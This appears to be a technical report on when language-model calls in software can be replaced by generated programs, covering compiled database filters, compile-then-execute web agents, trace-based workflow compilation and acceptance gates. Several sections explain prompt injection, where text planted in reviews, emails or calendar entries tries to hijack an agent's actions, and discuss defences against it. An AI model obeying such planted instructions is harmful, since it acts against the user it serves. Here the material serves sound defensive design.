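# Compile-time and run-time use of language models in software: when a generated program can replace model calls

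## Where a model can sit in a program

A language model takes in a piece of text, called the prompt, and produces text in reply. Software can use a model in two ways. A program can send it a prompt whenever it needs an answer, as when a help desk asks a model which team should handle each incoming ticket. Or a developer can have the model write ordinary code that sorts tickets, which then runs without the model. Many systems do both. The choice affects what the software costs, how it handles unfamiliar inputs, and what an attacker can achieve by planting text where the software will read it.

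Each exchange with a model, or model call, takes time and money. In *AUTO*, Jaber and Jaber (2026) measured 904 milliseconds and about $0.000056 for a small commercial model to route one ticket. That expense is negligible for one ticket but adds up for a company that routes tickets all day. The same prompt may also produce a different answer the next time it is used.

Programmers distinguish compile time, when a compiler translates source code into machine instructions, from run time, when the resulting program runs. In this report, compile time is when a language model writes or revises a program before it runs, and run time is when that program handles real inputs. A compiled program is ordinary code that a model wrote at compile time and that stays unchanged while it runs.

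### One filter, written two ways

Suppose a table lists courses, with a title, a subject and a difficulty for each, and a user wants the "beginner-friendly machine learning courses". This is the running example of Dong and Wang (2026), in *From Interpretation to Compilation*, a proposal for database systems that accept conditions in plain English. No column holds the answer. Finding it takes a semantic judgement, a decision that depends on what text means and not on its exact form. Existing systems commonly put the question to a model one row at a time:

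```python
selected = []
for row in courses:
    if ask_model("Beginner-friendly machine learning course?", row) == "yes":
        selected.append(row)
```

With 10,000 courses, the loop makes 10,000 calls. Matching two tables can take many more, because the program may need a call for every pair of rows. Two tables of 1,000 rows have a million pairs.

Dong and Wang make a single call instead. Their prompt gives the model the condition and the column names, asks for a Python function that returns true or false, and forbids any model call inside that function. Slightly condensed, the result looks like this:

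```python
TERMS = ["Machine Learning", "ML", "Deep Learning",
         "DL", "Artificial Intelligence", "AI"]

def keep(row):
    words = row["title"] + " " + row["subject"]
    on_topic = any(term in words for term in TERMS)
    return on_topic and row["difficulty"] == "beginner"
```

The function processes a table in milliseconds, and in Dong and Wang's tests compiled filters agreed with the row-by-row model on about 91% of rows. Some of the disagreements could come from text matching like this function's. It looks for the letters "ML" anywhere, so it passes a beginners' course titled "HTML Basics". It rejects "Introduction to machine learning", which is in lower case, unless the subject column contains one of the terms. It also rejects "Neural Networks for Everyone" if the subject is computer science. These are silent errors, which raise no exception and look like normal results. A model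 that read each row would probably get all three courses right, but nobody can inspect the rule it applies, whereas anyone who knows a little Python can read and repair this function.

### Four arrangements

The two versions of the filter share the same control flow, meaning which operations a program can perform, in what order and under what conditions. Both go down the table, test each row and keep the ones that pass. The loop cannot send an email, whatever the model replies. When the model also chooses what happens next, its replies affect the control flow.

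A **reactive agent** is a system in which the model reads each new observation and then chooses the next action. This pattern is usually called ReAct, and most web agents follow it. *Web Agents Should Adopt the Compile-and-Execute Paradigm* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2026) summarizes it as a short loop that observes the page, gives the model the goal, the history and the page, carries out the action the model picks, adds the step to the history, and repeats. The model acts through the surrounding software. In the coding agents that *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) describes, the model outputs a tool name and arguments, and the software runs the tool and appends the result to the text the model reads next. Asked to add the best noise-cancelling headphones under $200 to a shopping cart, a reactive agent might search, open a listing, read the reviews, go back and open another. Nobody can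 write its control flow in advance, because the model chooses each step only after seeing the current page.

Strangers wrote those reviews, and the model reads them in the same prompt as the user's request. This allows prompt injection, an attack that tries to change what a model does by hiding instructions in content it reads. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) explains that the name comes from SQL injection, an older attack on databases. According to *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026), the danger is that the model may follow the planted instructions as if they came from the user. In a reactive agent, the planted text arrives just before the model picks an action, so it can lead to actions that the user never requested.

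An agent can instead **write a new program for each request, before it reads any data**. *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (Chow, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes Baya, a web agent that works this way. A model takes the user's request and a documented list of the operations a website offers, writes a Python program, and tests it on simulated responses before the program contacts the live site. For the headphones, the program would search, drop everything above $200, sort by rating and add the top item to the cart. Page content can supply the prices and ratings, or determine which of the program's existing branches runs. If the program fails, the model gets a restricted error report and repairs the code without seeing the page.

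Each new request starts the whole process again, so repeating a task does not save model calls. Baya took about four minutes longer per task than a reactive agent that also had access to website interfaces. In return, no third-party text influences its control flow.

**A program written once and reused** spreads the work of writing it over many runs. *Metadata-Driven AI* (Pawlak, Sulejmani and Cabot, 2026) describes a case with 10,000 reports of aircraft hitting wildlife. The user asks which five species caused the highest total damage cost. The model receives about four kilobytes of description (column names, types, ranges, some sample values) but no rows, and returns a short JavaScript program that adds up the costs by species. The program runs on the user's machine and ranks Canada geese first, at $15.4 million over 190 strikes. The user's software stores the program and, when next year's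 file arrives with the same structure, runs it again without a model call.

Finally, **a fixed program can contain narrow model calls**. A narrow model call has no tools, a fixed prompt and a fixed output format, and it returns only a value. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of an assistant that must send today's schedule to the user's boss. In outline:

```python
schedule = calendar.read(today)
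text = ask_model("Format this schedule", schedule)
email.write(text, boss_address)
```

A malicious calendar entry can change the wording of the email, which is outcome manipulation. It cannot make the program send a second email or delete a file, which would be control-flow hijacking, because the program has no code that does either. Trooskens, Sharma and colleagues (2026) process invoices this way in *Compiled AI*. Static code handles branching, retries and errors, and a model extracts fields from badly scanned pages.

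The row-by-row course filter belongs here too. Its model only returns yes or no, so replacing it with the generated function saves model calls without changing the control flow. The two can also be combined, with code checking the difficulty column and the model judging only whether the remaining courses are about machine learning.

*From Static Templates to Dynamic Runtime Graphs* (Yue, Bhandari and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agent workflows, sorts systems by whether their structure becomes final before deployment, before a particular run, or during that run. The arrangements in this section differ in the same way.

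| Arrangement | Who decides the operations, and when | Who decides the values, and when |
|---|---|---|
| Reactive agent | The model, after each observation | The model, at each step |
| Program written afresh for each request | The model, once per request, before it reads any data | Code, at run time |
| Program written once and reused | The model, once for many runs | Code, at run time |
| Fixed program with narrow model calls | The model or a programmer, before the run | Code for most values, a model for a few, at run time |

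Real systems combine rows of the table. For example, a program for a single request may contain narrow model calls. *When to Compile a Computer-Use Agent?* (2026) describes reusable programs that still need one model call per task to extract the parameters from the user's wording. Jaber and Jaber add a guard that checks whether each input is familiar enough for their compiled program and sends unfamiliar inputs back to the original agent.

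### Where the compiler analogy fails

A conventional compiler must preserve the meaning of the source program, which the language standard defines exactly. Two compilers may produce quite different machine code as long as both versions behave as the standard requires. Database engines that compile SQL queries also preserve meaning. Dong and Wang contrast this with their own method, whose output only approximates what the model would have answered.

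"Beginner-friendly" has no standard definition. One reader would check the difficulty column, another would look for courses without prerequisites, and a third would include a gentle course at intermediate level. The model has to choose one interpretation when it writes the function, and it may choose a different one next time.

Code generated twice from the same prompt may differ only in style, or it may differ in correctness. In *Co-Located Tests, Better AI Code* (2026), Anthropic's Haiku 4.5 produced six distinct files over fifty runs of one prompt at temperature zero, a setting that should remove most of the randomness from a model's output. The files differed only in such things as variable names, spacing and comments. *The Illusion of Safety* (2026), a study of generated C++ code, cites earlier research in which ChatGPT's answers to a repeated query also varied in correctness. It seems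 wise to plan for that kind of variation with a request as loose as the course filter. A temperature setting also doesn't help once somebody rewords the prompt or the provider updates the model, as Loukides (2024) pointed out in *Can Language Models Replace Compilers?*. Unlike a prompt, source code can serve as the layer of a system that settles what the software does, which Loukides calls the "repository of determinism", a phrase borrowed from the programmer Kevlin Henney.

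A generated program stays the same between runs, but a model asked to write it again may produce a different one. The course filter gives the same answer for the same row every time, including the wrong answer for "HTML Basics". Somebody would have to check a new version of the filter from the start, so the code is what developers should store, review and test.

There is a strict condition under which a model can stand in for a compiler. Henniger, Chong and Amin (2026), in *Djinnlang*, accept a specification only if it allows exactly one output for each valid input. Let $pre(x)$ mean that $x$ is a valid input, and $q(x,o)$ that output $o$ satisfies the specification for $x$. The model must prove both of these statements:

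$$\forall x, o_1, o_2.\; pre(x) \land q(x,o_1) \land q(x,o_2) \Rightarrow o_1 = o_2$$

$$\forall x.\; pre(x) \Rightarrow \exists o.\; q(x,o)$$

The upper statement rules out a second acceptable answer, and the lower one guarantees that an answer exists. For example, the specification for finding the largest number in a non-empty list has two lines: the result is in the list, and no member of the list exceeds it. Only one number satisfies both. The model can then write any code, along with a proof that the code meets the specification, and a separate program, the Dafny verifier, checks all the proofs. Anyone can discard the code and generate it again, because every version that passes gives the same outputs, though perhaps at a different speed.

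The course filter could meet this condition only if someone first replaced "beginner-friendly" with a test on the columns. Choosing that test would require the person to make the judgement the model was supposed to make.

*DSPy* (Khattab, Singhvi and colleagues, 2023) uses "compile" in a different sense, to mean tuning a program that still calls a model when it runs. A developer declares a step, such as one that takes a question and returns an answer, and supplies a few inputs and a scoring rule. The DSPy compiler runs the program on those inputs, collects the runs that score well and adds them to the prompt as worked examples. It can also retrain the model on them. The current DSPy website still uses the word this way. In the course filter, DSPy would keep the row-by-row loop and improve the question sent to the model for each row.

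### Origins

Having a model write something for other software to execute began with databases. In text-to-SQL, a system turns a question in ordinary language into a query, and the database runs it. *Next-Generation Database Interfaces* (2024) traces the task from hand-written rules to pre-trained models and then to large language models. *LLM+P* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) applied the same division of labour to robot planning. GPT-4 translated a problem from English into a formal planning language, and a classical planner, a search program, found the solution. On block-stacking tasks this produced optimal plans 90% of the time, against 15% when GPT-4 planned by itself. Newer models have largely overcome that weakness. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, 2025) reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 of 360 new planning tasks and the strongest classical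 planner 234, so the case for handing work to ordinary software now rests more on cost and repeatability. Alchemist, a system from 2024, applied the idea to data labelling. In *The ALCHEmist* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4 wrote ten labelling programs for a set of 7,569 medical documents instead of reading every document, which cut the bill from about $1,200 to $0.70.

### What the choice puts at stake

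Whether to move a model out of run time, or confine it to narrow calls, depends partly on how much the software must adapt while it runs. A reactive agent can notice that a page has changed and try another approach, whereas a compiled program does only what its code provides for. Some requests can't be turned into a program in advance. Chow and colleagues give the example of a user who tells an agent to open the inbox, find the email from the boss and do whatever it says.

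A fixed control flow changes the attack surface, the set of places where an attacker can interfere. Text planted by an attacker can't add operations, but it can still influence a narrow model call. Generated code may also contain security flaws of its own.

Some judgements are harder to translate into code than others, and Alchemist's results with GPT-3.5 varied sharply by task. Classifiers trained on the programs' labels reached 96.8% accuracy at sorting cancer documents by topic, against 71.6% for classifiers trained on the model's own labels. At sorting Yelp reviews into favourable and unfavourable, classifiers trained on the programs' labels reached only 57.5%, against 84.5% for those trained on the model's. Keywords are much more useful for identifying a cancer document's topic than for recognising an unfavourable review.

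## Sorting tasks and values by when they can be decided

To choose between code and a model call, a programmer can first list the operations that a task involves and the values that each operation needs, then check which of these can be settled before seeing the data. A price limit can be set in advance. The name of the cheapest product depends on the data, but the programmer can write a rule for finding it that the program applies at run time. Deciding whether a review complains about comfort may take a model. It makes sense to sort whole tasks before single values, because some tasks involve operations that nobody can list in advance.

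### Three classes of task

Piet and colleagues ask whether someone could write a program for a task from the user's request and a description of the website's operations, without seeing any of the site's content. They call a task *safe* if ordinary code can do all of it. For example, buying the best-rated headphones under $200 is safe because the shop stores prices and ratings as numbers.

A task is *safe with influence* if a programmer can fix the operations in advance but a model has to interpret some of the content. For example, to summarise the reviews of a pair of headphones, a program finds the product, fetches its reviews and passes them to a narrow model call. A dishonest review can still distort the summary, and this outcome manipulation is the "influence" in the name.

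*Replan-needed* tasks involve operations that can be known only from content read at run time. An example is "Do whatever my boss's email says", since the boss might ask for a meeting, a refund or a copy of a contract.

A small change to a request can move it to another class. If the user wants headphones that are comfortable with glasses, no column holds the answer and a model has to read the reviews. The boss's email can move the other way if the possible actions are limited to a short list. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) suggests letting a model choose from such a list based on an email's contents: schedule a meeting, send an out-of-office reply or forward the message. A program can contain all three operations and use one narrow model call to pick between them. The user then has to personally handle any other request from the boss.

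### How WebArena's tasks divide

Piet and colleagues applied their classes to WebArena, a benchmark that tests web agents on self-hosted copies of six websites. For each site, one of six annotators labelled all the tasks, and then all six reviewed the labels and discussed disagreements until they agreed.

| Website | Tasks | Code only | Code with narrow model calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online shop | 192 | 154 (80%) | 38 (20%) |
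| Shop administration | 184 | 151 (82%) | 33 (18%) |
| Discussion forum | 129 | 106 (82%) | 23 (18%) |
| GitLab (code hosting) | 204 | 185 (91%) | 19 (9%) |
| Map | 128 | 101 (79%) | 27 (21%) |
| Wikipedia | 23 | 2 (9%) | 21 (91%) |
| All | 860 | 699 (81%) | 161 (19%) |

They put no task in the replan-needed class. (The benchmark has 812 tasks by the count in *Surfer 2* (2025), so the 860 may include tasks that span two sites once for each site.)

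Wikipedia reverses the pattern because its facts are written in prose. A program can fetch the article about a person, but it needs a model to find the birthplace in the text. It also needs a model in the shop when a user asks for the cheapest dock with at least eleven slots, because sellers write the number of slots in different ways. If the shop stored that number in a separate field, ordinary code could do the task.

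Some of the 161 tasks may not need a model at run time. One map task refers to the "Liberty Bell city", and Piet and colleagues count identifying it as Philadelphia as a job for a run-time call. But the answer depends only on the request and general knowledge, so the model that writes the program could put "Philadelphia" in the code.

Some evidence suggests that the annotators' figure is high. When Chow and colleagues tested their web agent Baya, only 13 of the 627 programs it generated (2.1%) contained a model call, whereas the annotators had expected about 16% on the four sites Baya covers. The comparison is imperfect, because a program without a model call may be a worse program. Baya prompts the model to prefer deterministic matching wherever possible, and 105 of the programs used approximate string matching. That method works for a misremembered product name but would do badly on a request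 for reviewers who found the ear cups too small, since reviewers can make that complaint without using the word "small".

### Limits of the WebArena count

The annotators assumed that every website offers a complete, documented and trustworthy set of operations, but real websites often don't. WebArena's forum software exposes 16 operations to programs, which are enough for 33% of the forum's 129 tasks, although the annotators judged that a program could do all 129. Even GitLab, which offers hundreds of operations, has functions that users can reach only by clicking through the site. Piet and colleagues regard this gap as their main finding, because it means that missing interfaces block compiled programs on these tasks, rather than any need for a model to react to each page. For someone automating a third-party website today, the gap makes the 100% figure an upper bound. The assumption is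 probably much closer to the truth for someone whose data sits in a company database.

The count also records annotators' judgements that a suitable program could exist, rather than results from a working agent, so it doesn't show that a model can write such a program. Baya later completed most of the WebArena tasks it was tested on, which gives the judgements some support, but it failed on some tasks that the annotators had classed as programmable.

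Benchmark tasks are also unusually clear. Even so, Chow and colleagues had to drop 42 of WebArena's 623 single-site tasks because the request was ambiguous or underspecified, or because no agent could complete it reliably. They expect real requests to be less well defined. Piet and colleagues describe how this can make a fixed program fail. A user asks for the "COVID location tracker" project, but the search returns nothing because the project's description omits the word "tracker". A compiled program stops there unless its code handles an empty result, whereas a reactive agent would see the empty page and try "COVID location". A misspelling such as "furnture" causes the same problem.

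Much of this ambiguity is in the request, not the data, so an agent can resolve it at compile time. Before writing any code, it can ask whether "my projects" means projects the user created or those assigned to them. It can also write the retry into the program. Neither remedy helps with a problem that nobody anticipated.

Other benchmarks contain tasks that need replanning. AgentDojo, a common test of defences against prompt injection, has 97 tasks in simulated office, travel, banking and chat applications. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) counts 6 of them as needing a plan that changes during the run. In a classification by Costa and colleagues a year earlier, "data-dependent" tasks make up 5% of the office tasks, 10% of travel, 43.8% of banking and 42.9% of chat, or about 20 of the 97.

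The two counts differ because Costa and colleagues draw the line elsewhere. Let $D$ be the set of states the data might be in, and $S(d)$ the set of action sequences that solve the task when the data is in state $d$. Leaving out model queries, a task is data-independent if at least one sequence works in every state:

$$\bigcap_{d \in D} S(d) \neq \varnothing$$

Suppose a user asks an assistant to read three emails and create a calendar event if one of them requests a meeting. The task is data-dependent because the correct sequence of actions depends on what the emails say. A programmer can still write it in advance with one `if` statement and a narrow model call to recognise the request. Someone deciding whether to compile a task should therefore ask whether one program covers every possible state of the data, which is a looser requirement than having one sequence of actions that does.

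Li and colleagues built a benchmark of 60 tasks that all need replanning. The tasks average 7.1 steps, against 3.5 in AgentDojo, and each requires the agent to follow a helpful instruction from a third party. Agents using defences that commit to a plan at the start lost much of their ability to complete the tasks. This is a fair warning about what WebArena leaves out, but the line between tasks that can be planned in advance and tasks that need replanning is less firm than the benchmark suggests. One example of a helpful instruction in the benchmark is a message on a checkout page telling the visitor to log in first. If the shop's documentation listed login as a condition of checkout, a programmer could have included that step from the beginning.

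The share of tasks that needed replanning was zero on one benchmark, about 6% on another and 100% on a third, where every task was chosen because it needed replanning. None of these figures predicts the share in a particular company's work. A company could get a better estimate by sorting a few dozen of its real requests by hand, using the interfaces it has.

Piet and colleagues leave three kinds of work to reactive agents. The first is work on websites whose structure changes often, where somebody would have to keep repairing the interface. The second is exploration, where the agent needs outside data before anyone can write the program. The third is work across many websites, some of which nobody has prepared. *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?* (2026) supports a similar boundary with a different kind of test, comparing agents that planned all their tool calls at the start with agents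 that planned step by step. It found no statistical evidence that step-by-step planning worked better on well-defined data tasks, but allows that such planning may still have an advantage in exploratory or highly dynamic tasks.

A compiled program may also encounter a failure it has no code to handle. Piet and colleagues warn against silently handing the task to a reactive agent, because planted text could then influence the agent's actions again. They propose that the program stop and report the error, or that the model rewrite the program using an error code and the user's clarification. If the user explicitly agrees, a reactive agent can take over with reduced permissions, such as read-only access.

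### Where each value comes from

Once the operations are fixed, each of them still needs its values. El Yadouni and Li (2026), in *TraceCompiler*, classify values by their origin. Their system starts from traces, which are records of the tool calls that an agent made and the arguments it passed. It collects at least three traces of the same kind of task, removes retries and dead ends, and writes a workflow that does the useful part. The analysis itself is the work of a language model that follows a long set of written instructions. For every argument of every call, it assigns one of five classes. Here they are, applied to the headphones purchase:

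| Class | Origin of the value | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | The same in every run, and not taken from the request | The user's account number at the shop |
| User input | The request | The $200 limit |
| Copied output | An earlier call, unchanged | The product number that the search returns and the cart needs |
| Transform | A fixed computation on an earlier call's output | The highest rating among the products found |
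| Open model decision | An interpretation made at run time | Whether reviewers found the ear cups too small |

A model call while the program runs is justified only by a decision that needs a model and can't be made beforehand. If a task has no such decisions, the program can run without a model, except for any call that turns the user's wording into inputs.

El Yadouni and Li classify a value by how it behaves, because its name can be misleading. A password and an access token both look like login details, but the password stays the same from run to run, so it can be a constant. The login call returns the token, which may expire, so the token has to be a copied output. If a programmer pasted a token into the code, the program would pass its tests and fail some hours later.

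A value that is the same in every trace may not be a true constant if there are only a few traces. Three runs might all use the same currency because the company always does, or because the same person made all three. The traces would look identical in both cases, so somebody who knows the business has to say why the value stayed the same.

### When one call depends on another

A program must also specify which calls have to wait for others. Traces are a poor guide to this, because an agent that makes one call at a time puts its calls in some order even when the order doesn't matter.

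El Yadouni and Li accept that call *b* depends on call *a* only if *b* uses a value that *a* produced and nothing else could have supplied. The analysis must rule out the user's request, the constants, the default settings and the output of every other earlier call as sources. For each dependency it accepts, it records the argument, the value, the presumed source and the alternatives it excluded, so that a person can check the reasoning. If another source remains plausible, it marks the dependency as "suspected" and does not impose an order on the two calls.

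When a user asks to run one passage of text through three analysis tools, all three calls contain that passage. A program that only matched values might treat each call as dependent on the one before. Under the exclusion rule, the passage came from the user, so the three calls are independent and can run at the same time. The rule also catches dependencies between distant calls, such as one in El Yadouni and Li's traces where the agent used a password it had read nine calls earlier.

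El Yadouni and Li tested the method on T1, a collection of machine-generated travel-planning dialogues that come with correct plans. The language model got 248 of 250 dependencies right, for a precision (the share of reported dependencies that are real) and recall (the share of real dependencies that are reported) of 0.992. That was a single run on a small part of the data, and they did not record the model version. They therefore also wrote a simplified version of the rule as an ordinary program and ran it on all 15,775 dependencies in T1's training portion.

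| Method on T1 | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Treat every two consecutive calls as dependent | 0.584 | 0.908 |
| Simplified rule: choose the most recent plausible source | 0.928 | 0.943 |
| Same candidates, but choose one at random | 0.403 | 0.440 |
| Accept a dependency only if one candidate remains | 1.000 | 0.071 |

The simplified rule does far better than reading dependencies off the order of calls, but the random choice shows that exclusion contributed little to its score. An average of 8.2 candidates remained after exclusion, and the program did well because the most recent one was usually right. When El Yadouni and Li let it report a dependency only if a single candidate remained, it found only 7% of the dependencies. The score of 0.928 is therefore good evidence for picking the latest plausible source. The full exclusion rule is supported only by the 250-item run and the sensible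 argument that a person can audit its results.

In a second test, on session tokens in simulated apps, the rule had a precision of 0.993 and a recall of 0.970. El Yadouni and Li call this test a self-consistency check because they built the answer key using nearly the same assumption as the rule.

### A payment request and a playlist

El Yadouni and Li compiled two tasks from AppWorld, a simulator of everyday apps in which researchers test agents. They had three traces of each task. In one task, the agent asks somebody for money on Venmo, an American payment app. It made 34 calls across the three traces. About half looked things up in the apps' documentation, which an agent needs while working out what to do but a finished program does not. In one trace, the agent also retried a login with corrected details.

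Removing these left 11 calls, three in each of two runs and five in the other, where the program had to page through a list of friends. The figure assumes that the user is already logged in. The access token was a copied output, so the only open model decision was the choice of recipient. The agent had found the recipient among the user's Venmo friends in two of the traces and had searched the phone's contacts in the other. Nothing in the traces showed why it chose one list or the other, so the analysis includes no rule for that choice.

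El Yadouni and Li tested the workflow on unseen cases by holding out one of the three traces at a time. The program could use only the ways of finding a recipient that appeared in the other two traces. If those failed, it had to escalate, meaning stop without sending a request. AppWorld ran seven checks on the outcome of each run. Two of the held-out runs passed all seven. In the third, the recipient was only in the phone's contacts, which neither of the other traces had used, so the program escalated and passed one check. In total, the three runs passed 15 of 21 checks.

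That run failed safely, because the program requested no money when it could not identify the person. The total is still weak evidence about compilation. It comes from one task and three runs, and El Yadouni and Li had no software to execute the workflow, so they copied it into simulator calls by hand. They also replaced the open model decision with hand-written rules for this test, so the score reflects both the workflow and those rules.

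They first claimed that the program needed both ways of finding a recipient, because the traces contained both. When they ran each one separately, searching the phone's contacts was enough in all three cases. Anyone working from logs could make the same mistake, because a trace shows which path an agent took but not which other paths would have worked.

In the other task, the agent uses songs from a Todoist to-do list to change a Spotify playlist. The three traces contain 106 calls, including 36 documentation lookups. The agent searched Spotify up to seven times in a run. These searches were necessary because each was for a different song, and a program can make them in parallel. The agent also fetched the list of Todoist projects twice with identical arguments and never used the result, so the analysis dropped those calls. The analysis had to compare arguments to tell these cases apart,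 because the number of repeats didn't distinguish them.

The compiler then refused to produce a program. In all three traces the agent had read the documentation for both adding and removing songs, but no recorded call showed which it did. A program based on the wrong guess would delete songs the user wanted to add.

The refusal was right given the evidence, but the evidence was avoidably poor. The exported traces used one name for the separate operations of showing a playlist, adding a song and removing a song, and they omitted the song and playlist identifiers. A log with the original names would probably have settled the matter. Anyone who plans to compile programs from an agent's past runs should keep the full logs, with exact operation names, arguments and the user's request.

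El Yadouni and Li do not know in how many scenarios the compiler would refuse in this way, since they compiled only two of AppWorld's 56 recurring scenarios of this kind. Across all 56, they found that documentation lookups and exact repeats made up 51.4% of the calls in the median scenario, which suggests that many calls could be removed.

### Actions that nobody can undo

The playlist case follows from a general rule in El Yadouni and Li's instructions. If an action is irreversible and the traces don't determine what it should be, the compiler must not produce a program. The compiler also may not leave the choice to a run-time model, on the grounds that such a model would have strictly less evidence than the analysis had.

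That reason is only partly convincing. A run-time model lacks the past traces, but it receives the new request, which may well contain the word "add" or "remove". In that case the direction is a user input. The programmer can make it a required field, and the program can prompt the user whenever the field is empty. This serves the purpose of the rule because no model has to guess the direction.

Somebody also has to decide which actions count as irreversible. El Yadouni and Li apply the word to playlist changes, which a user could mostly repair by hand. Sending money, publishing a message or deleting the only copy of a file are clearer cases. It seems reasonable to err on the side of labelling an action irreversible, since asking the user some extra questions may be much less harmful than taking an unwanted action that can't be undone.

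The Venmo workflow shows a gap in the rule. The instructions require a human decision when an irreversible action needs a value that the analysis could not place in any of the five classes. But "open model decision" is one of the five, so the recipient counts as classified, and a model chooses at run time whom to ask for money, with no human approval required. El Yadouni and Li acknowledge this and say that real deployments would need more approval steps than they tested.

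A stricter version of the rule would cover every value that determines what an irreversible action does, including its direction, recipient and amount. Each would have to be a constant, a user input, a copied output or a transform. If any remained an open model decision, the program would show the model's choice to a person and wait for approval. The hand-written rules in the Venmo test were already stricter than the workflow they stood in for. They required an explicit match on the recipient's name, and the program sent nothing without one.

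## Testing whether a judgement can be written as code

Code can make some of the decisions that may still seem to need a model at run time after a programmer has fixed a task's operations and traced its values. Suppose a help desk uses a model to decide whether each message asks for a refund. Before replacing the model with code, a developer should check three properties that are easy to confuse.

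The model's answers are *consistent* if the model gives the same answer each time it reads the same message. They are *expressible* if a program can reproduce them, including on messages that weren't used to write it. They are *correct* if they match what a competent person would say.

A model that detects refund requests by answering yes only when a message contains the word "refund" would be consistent, and one line of code could replace it, but it would be wrong about "I want my money back". A better model might classify nearly every message correctly and still be hard to replace, because customers ask for refunds in more ways than a list of phrases can cover. A developer therefore needs repeated runs to test whether the model is consistent, a program and new inputs to test whether code can express its judgement, and labels from people to test whether that judgement is correct.

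### How often a model repeats itself

Jaber and Jaber measured consistency before compiling anything. Their system, AUTO, records each step of an agent's work, including model calls and tool calls, and the protocol requires at least two recordings of every input. A step counts as deterministic if all its recordings have byte-for-byte identical output and none ended in an error. With GPT-5.4 mini at its default temperature, 87.1% of 560 recorded steps met that standard.

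| Step | Recordings | Repeated exactly |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting support tickets | 80 | 100% |
| Extracting fields | 80 | 100% |
| Routing requests by policy | 80 | 100% |
| Inbox: classifying a message | 80 | 100% |
| Inbox: setting its priority | 80 | 92.5% |
| Inbox: summarising it | 80 | 17.5% |
| Inbox: calling a tool | 80 | 100% |

The overall figure depends heavily on the mix of steps. Eighty steps were tool calls, which involve no judgement by the model, and without them the figure falls to 85%. An agent that mostly wrote summaries would score far lower, partly because the byte-for-byte standard counts a summary as a mismatch even when it differs only in wording and means the same thing.

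Two recordings are too few to reliably detect inconsistent answers to a borderline message. If a model gives a different answer one time in ten, two runs will still match with probability $0.9^2 + 0.1^2 = 0.82$, while ten runs would all match only about 35% of the time. A perfect score over 40 tickets is good evidence that the model's answers rarely vary, but there could easily be a few borderline tickets among them.

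A step can still be compilable if the model's answers show some inconsistency. In the priority step, three of the 40 messages each received two different priorities. A program would have to pick one of the two, which might be better for the help desk. But no program can match both recorded answers, so inconsistency limits how closely a program can agree with the recordings.

### AUTO's acceptance gate

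To test whether code could reproduce the answers, Jaber and Jaber wrote a contract for each kind of step before compiling it. The contract includes examples and sets the share of answers that must match. AUTO can produce a program in three ways. It can search through combinations of 17 simple operations. If that fails, a language model proposes programs, and AUTO runs each one on the recorded inputs and returns any mismatch to the model as a counterexample. It can also train a small classifier, such as a decision tree, on the recorded answers, so a successful compilation doesn't always produce readable rules.

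Every candidate then has to pass a gate. AUTO replays each distinct recorded input through the candidate and compares the output with the recording. The two must be identical unless the contract sets a lower threshold or lets another model judge whether two texts are equivalent. If AUTO can't measure a check, for example because the contract calls for a judge and nobody supplied one, the result is inconclusive and blocks release just as a failure does. This rule is worth copying in similar gates, because a skipped check can otherwise look like a successful one.

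| Step | Match required | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting support tickets | 95% | Passed, 40 of 40 |
| Routing by policy | 90% | Passed, 40 of 40 |
| Routing by policy, with a quarter of the inputs withheld | 90% | Passed, 36 of 40 |
| Inbox: classifying | Exact | Passed, 40 of 40 |
| Inbox: setting priority | Exact | Failed, because three inputs had conflicting recordings |
| Extracting fields | – | Refused, because no method produced a valid program |
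| Inbox: summarising | 80%, judged by a model | Failed, 17 of 40 |

The extraction step always gave the same answer when it received the same input, but AUTO still could not compile it. The step's outputs are JSON objects, which group several named fields together. AUTO's search has no operation for building an object, and its classifier accepts only text labels. The language model proposed a function that returned the same output for every input, and a counterexample showed that it was wrong.

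This refusal reflects the limits of an early tool more than the difficulty of extraction. An ordinary Python function can return a JSON object, and a few patterns may be enough to fill it in from documents with a regular layout. However, Trooskens and colleagues' invoice system still uses a model for badly scanned pages. Whether a judgement can be written as code depends partly on the language available.

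These passes also call for caution, because a program can pass a replay of recorded inputs by memorising them. Only the routing run with withheld inputs tested the program on new ones, and it passed at exactly the required 90%. If the program got all 30 familiar inputs right, it got only 6 of the 10 new ones right. The summary step passed with 85% on 20 tickets but fell to 42.5% on 40, which shows the limits of memorising more plainly. Jaber and Jaber designed all these inputs themselves, with only 20 to 40 per family. They say that a rerun on real traffic is the experiment that matters.

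### Filters, maps and joins

Dong and Wang tested whether judgements could be written as code for three database operations: filters like the one for courses, maps and joins. A map turns each row into a new value, such as the brand name in a product description. A join pairs rows from two tables when they satisfy some relationship. For each operation, they wrote 100 requests, compiled them with GPT-5 mini, and ran the same model on every row or pair for comparison. When compiling joins, they also gave the model a few sample rows from both tables so that it could identify which columns held comparable values. They then tried 95 more requests on movie data inside Palimpzest, an existing row-by-row system.

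| Operation | Agreement, standalone | F1, standalone | Agreement, in Palimpzest | F1, in Palimpzest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter | 91.4% | 0.890 | 97.2% | 0.888 |
| Map | 91.2% | 0.911 | 88.9% | 0.826 |
| Join | 99.4% | 0.961 | 99.8% | 0.882 |

F1 combines precision and recall, measured here against the model's answers, into one number between 0 and 1. It matters most for joins, where very few pairs match. If 30 of 900 pairs match, a function that rejects every pair agrees with the model on 96.7% of them, but its F1 is zero because it finds no matches. The joins' F1 of 0.882 is therefore more useful than their 99.8% agreement.

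The standalone filters had a precision of 0.975 and a recall of 0.887. They rarely kept a row that the model had rejected, but they dropped about one in nine of the rows it had kept. A keyword list that is slightly too short would produce this kind of error.

Map operations did worst in Palimpzest. Dong and Wang attribute this to their open-ended output, because a map can return almost anything, while a filter can return only true or false. They found that operations can be compiled almost exactly if they reduce to comparing strings, numbers or keys, but less well if they need world knowledge. For instance, a program needs a list of brands or a regular pattern in the text to find brand names, while a model can recognise many of them from its training.

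The tables were small. When Dong and Wang varied the size, the largest had 100 rows, or 900 pairs for a join. Agreement did not drop much over that range, but a larger table would contain more unusual rows. Dong and Wang also wrote the standalone requests themselves, and real users' requests might be vaguer.

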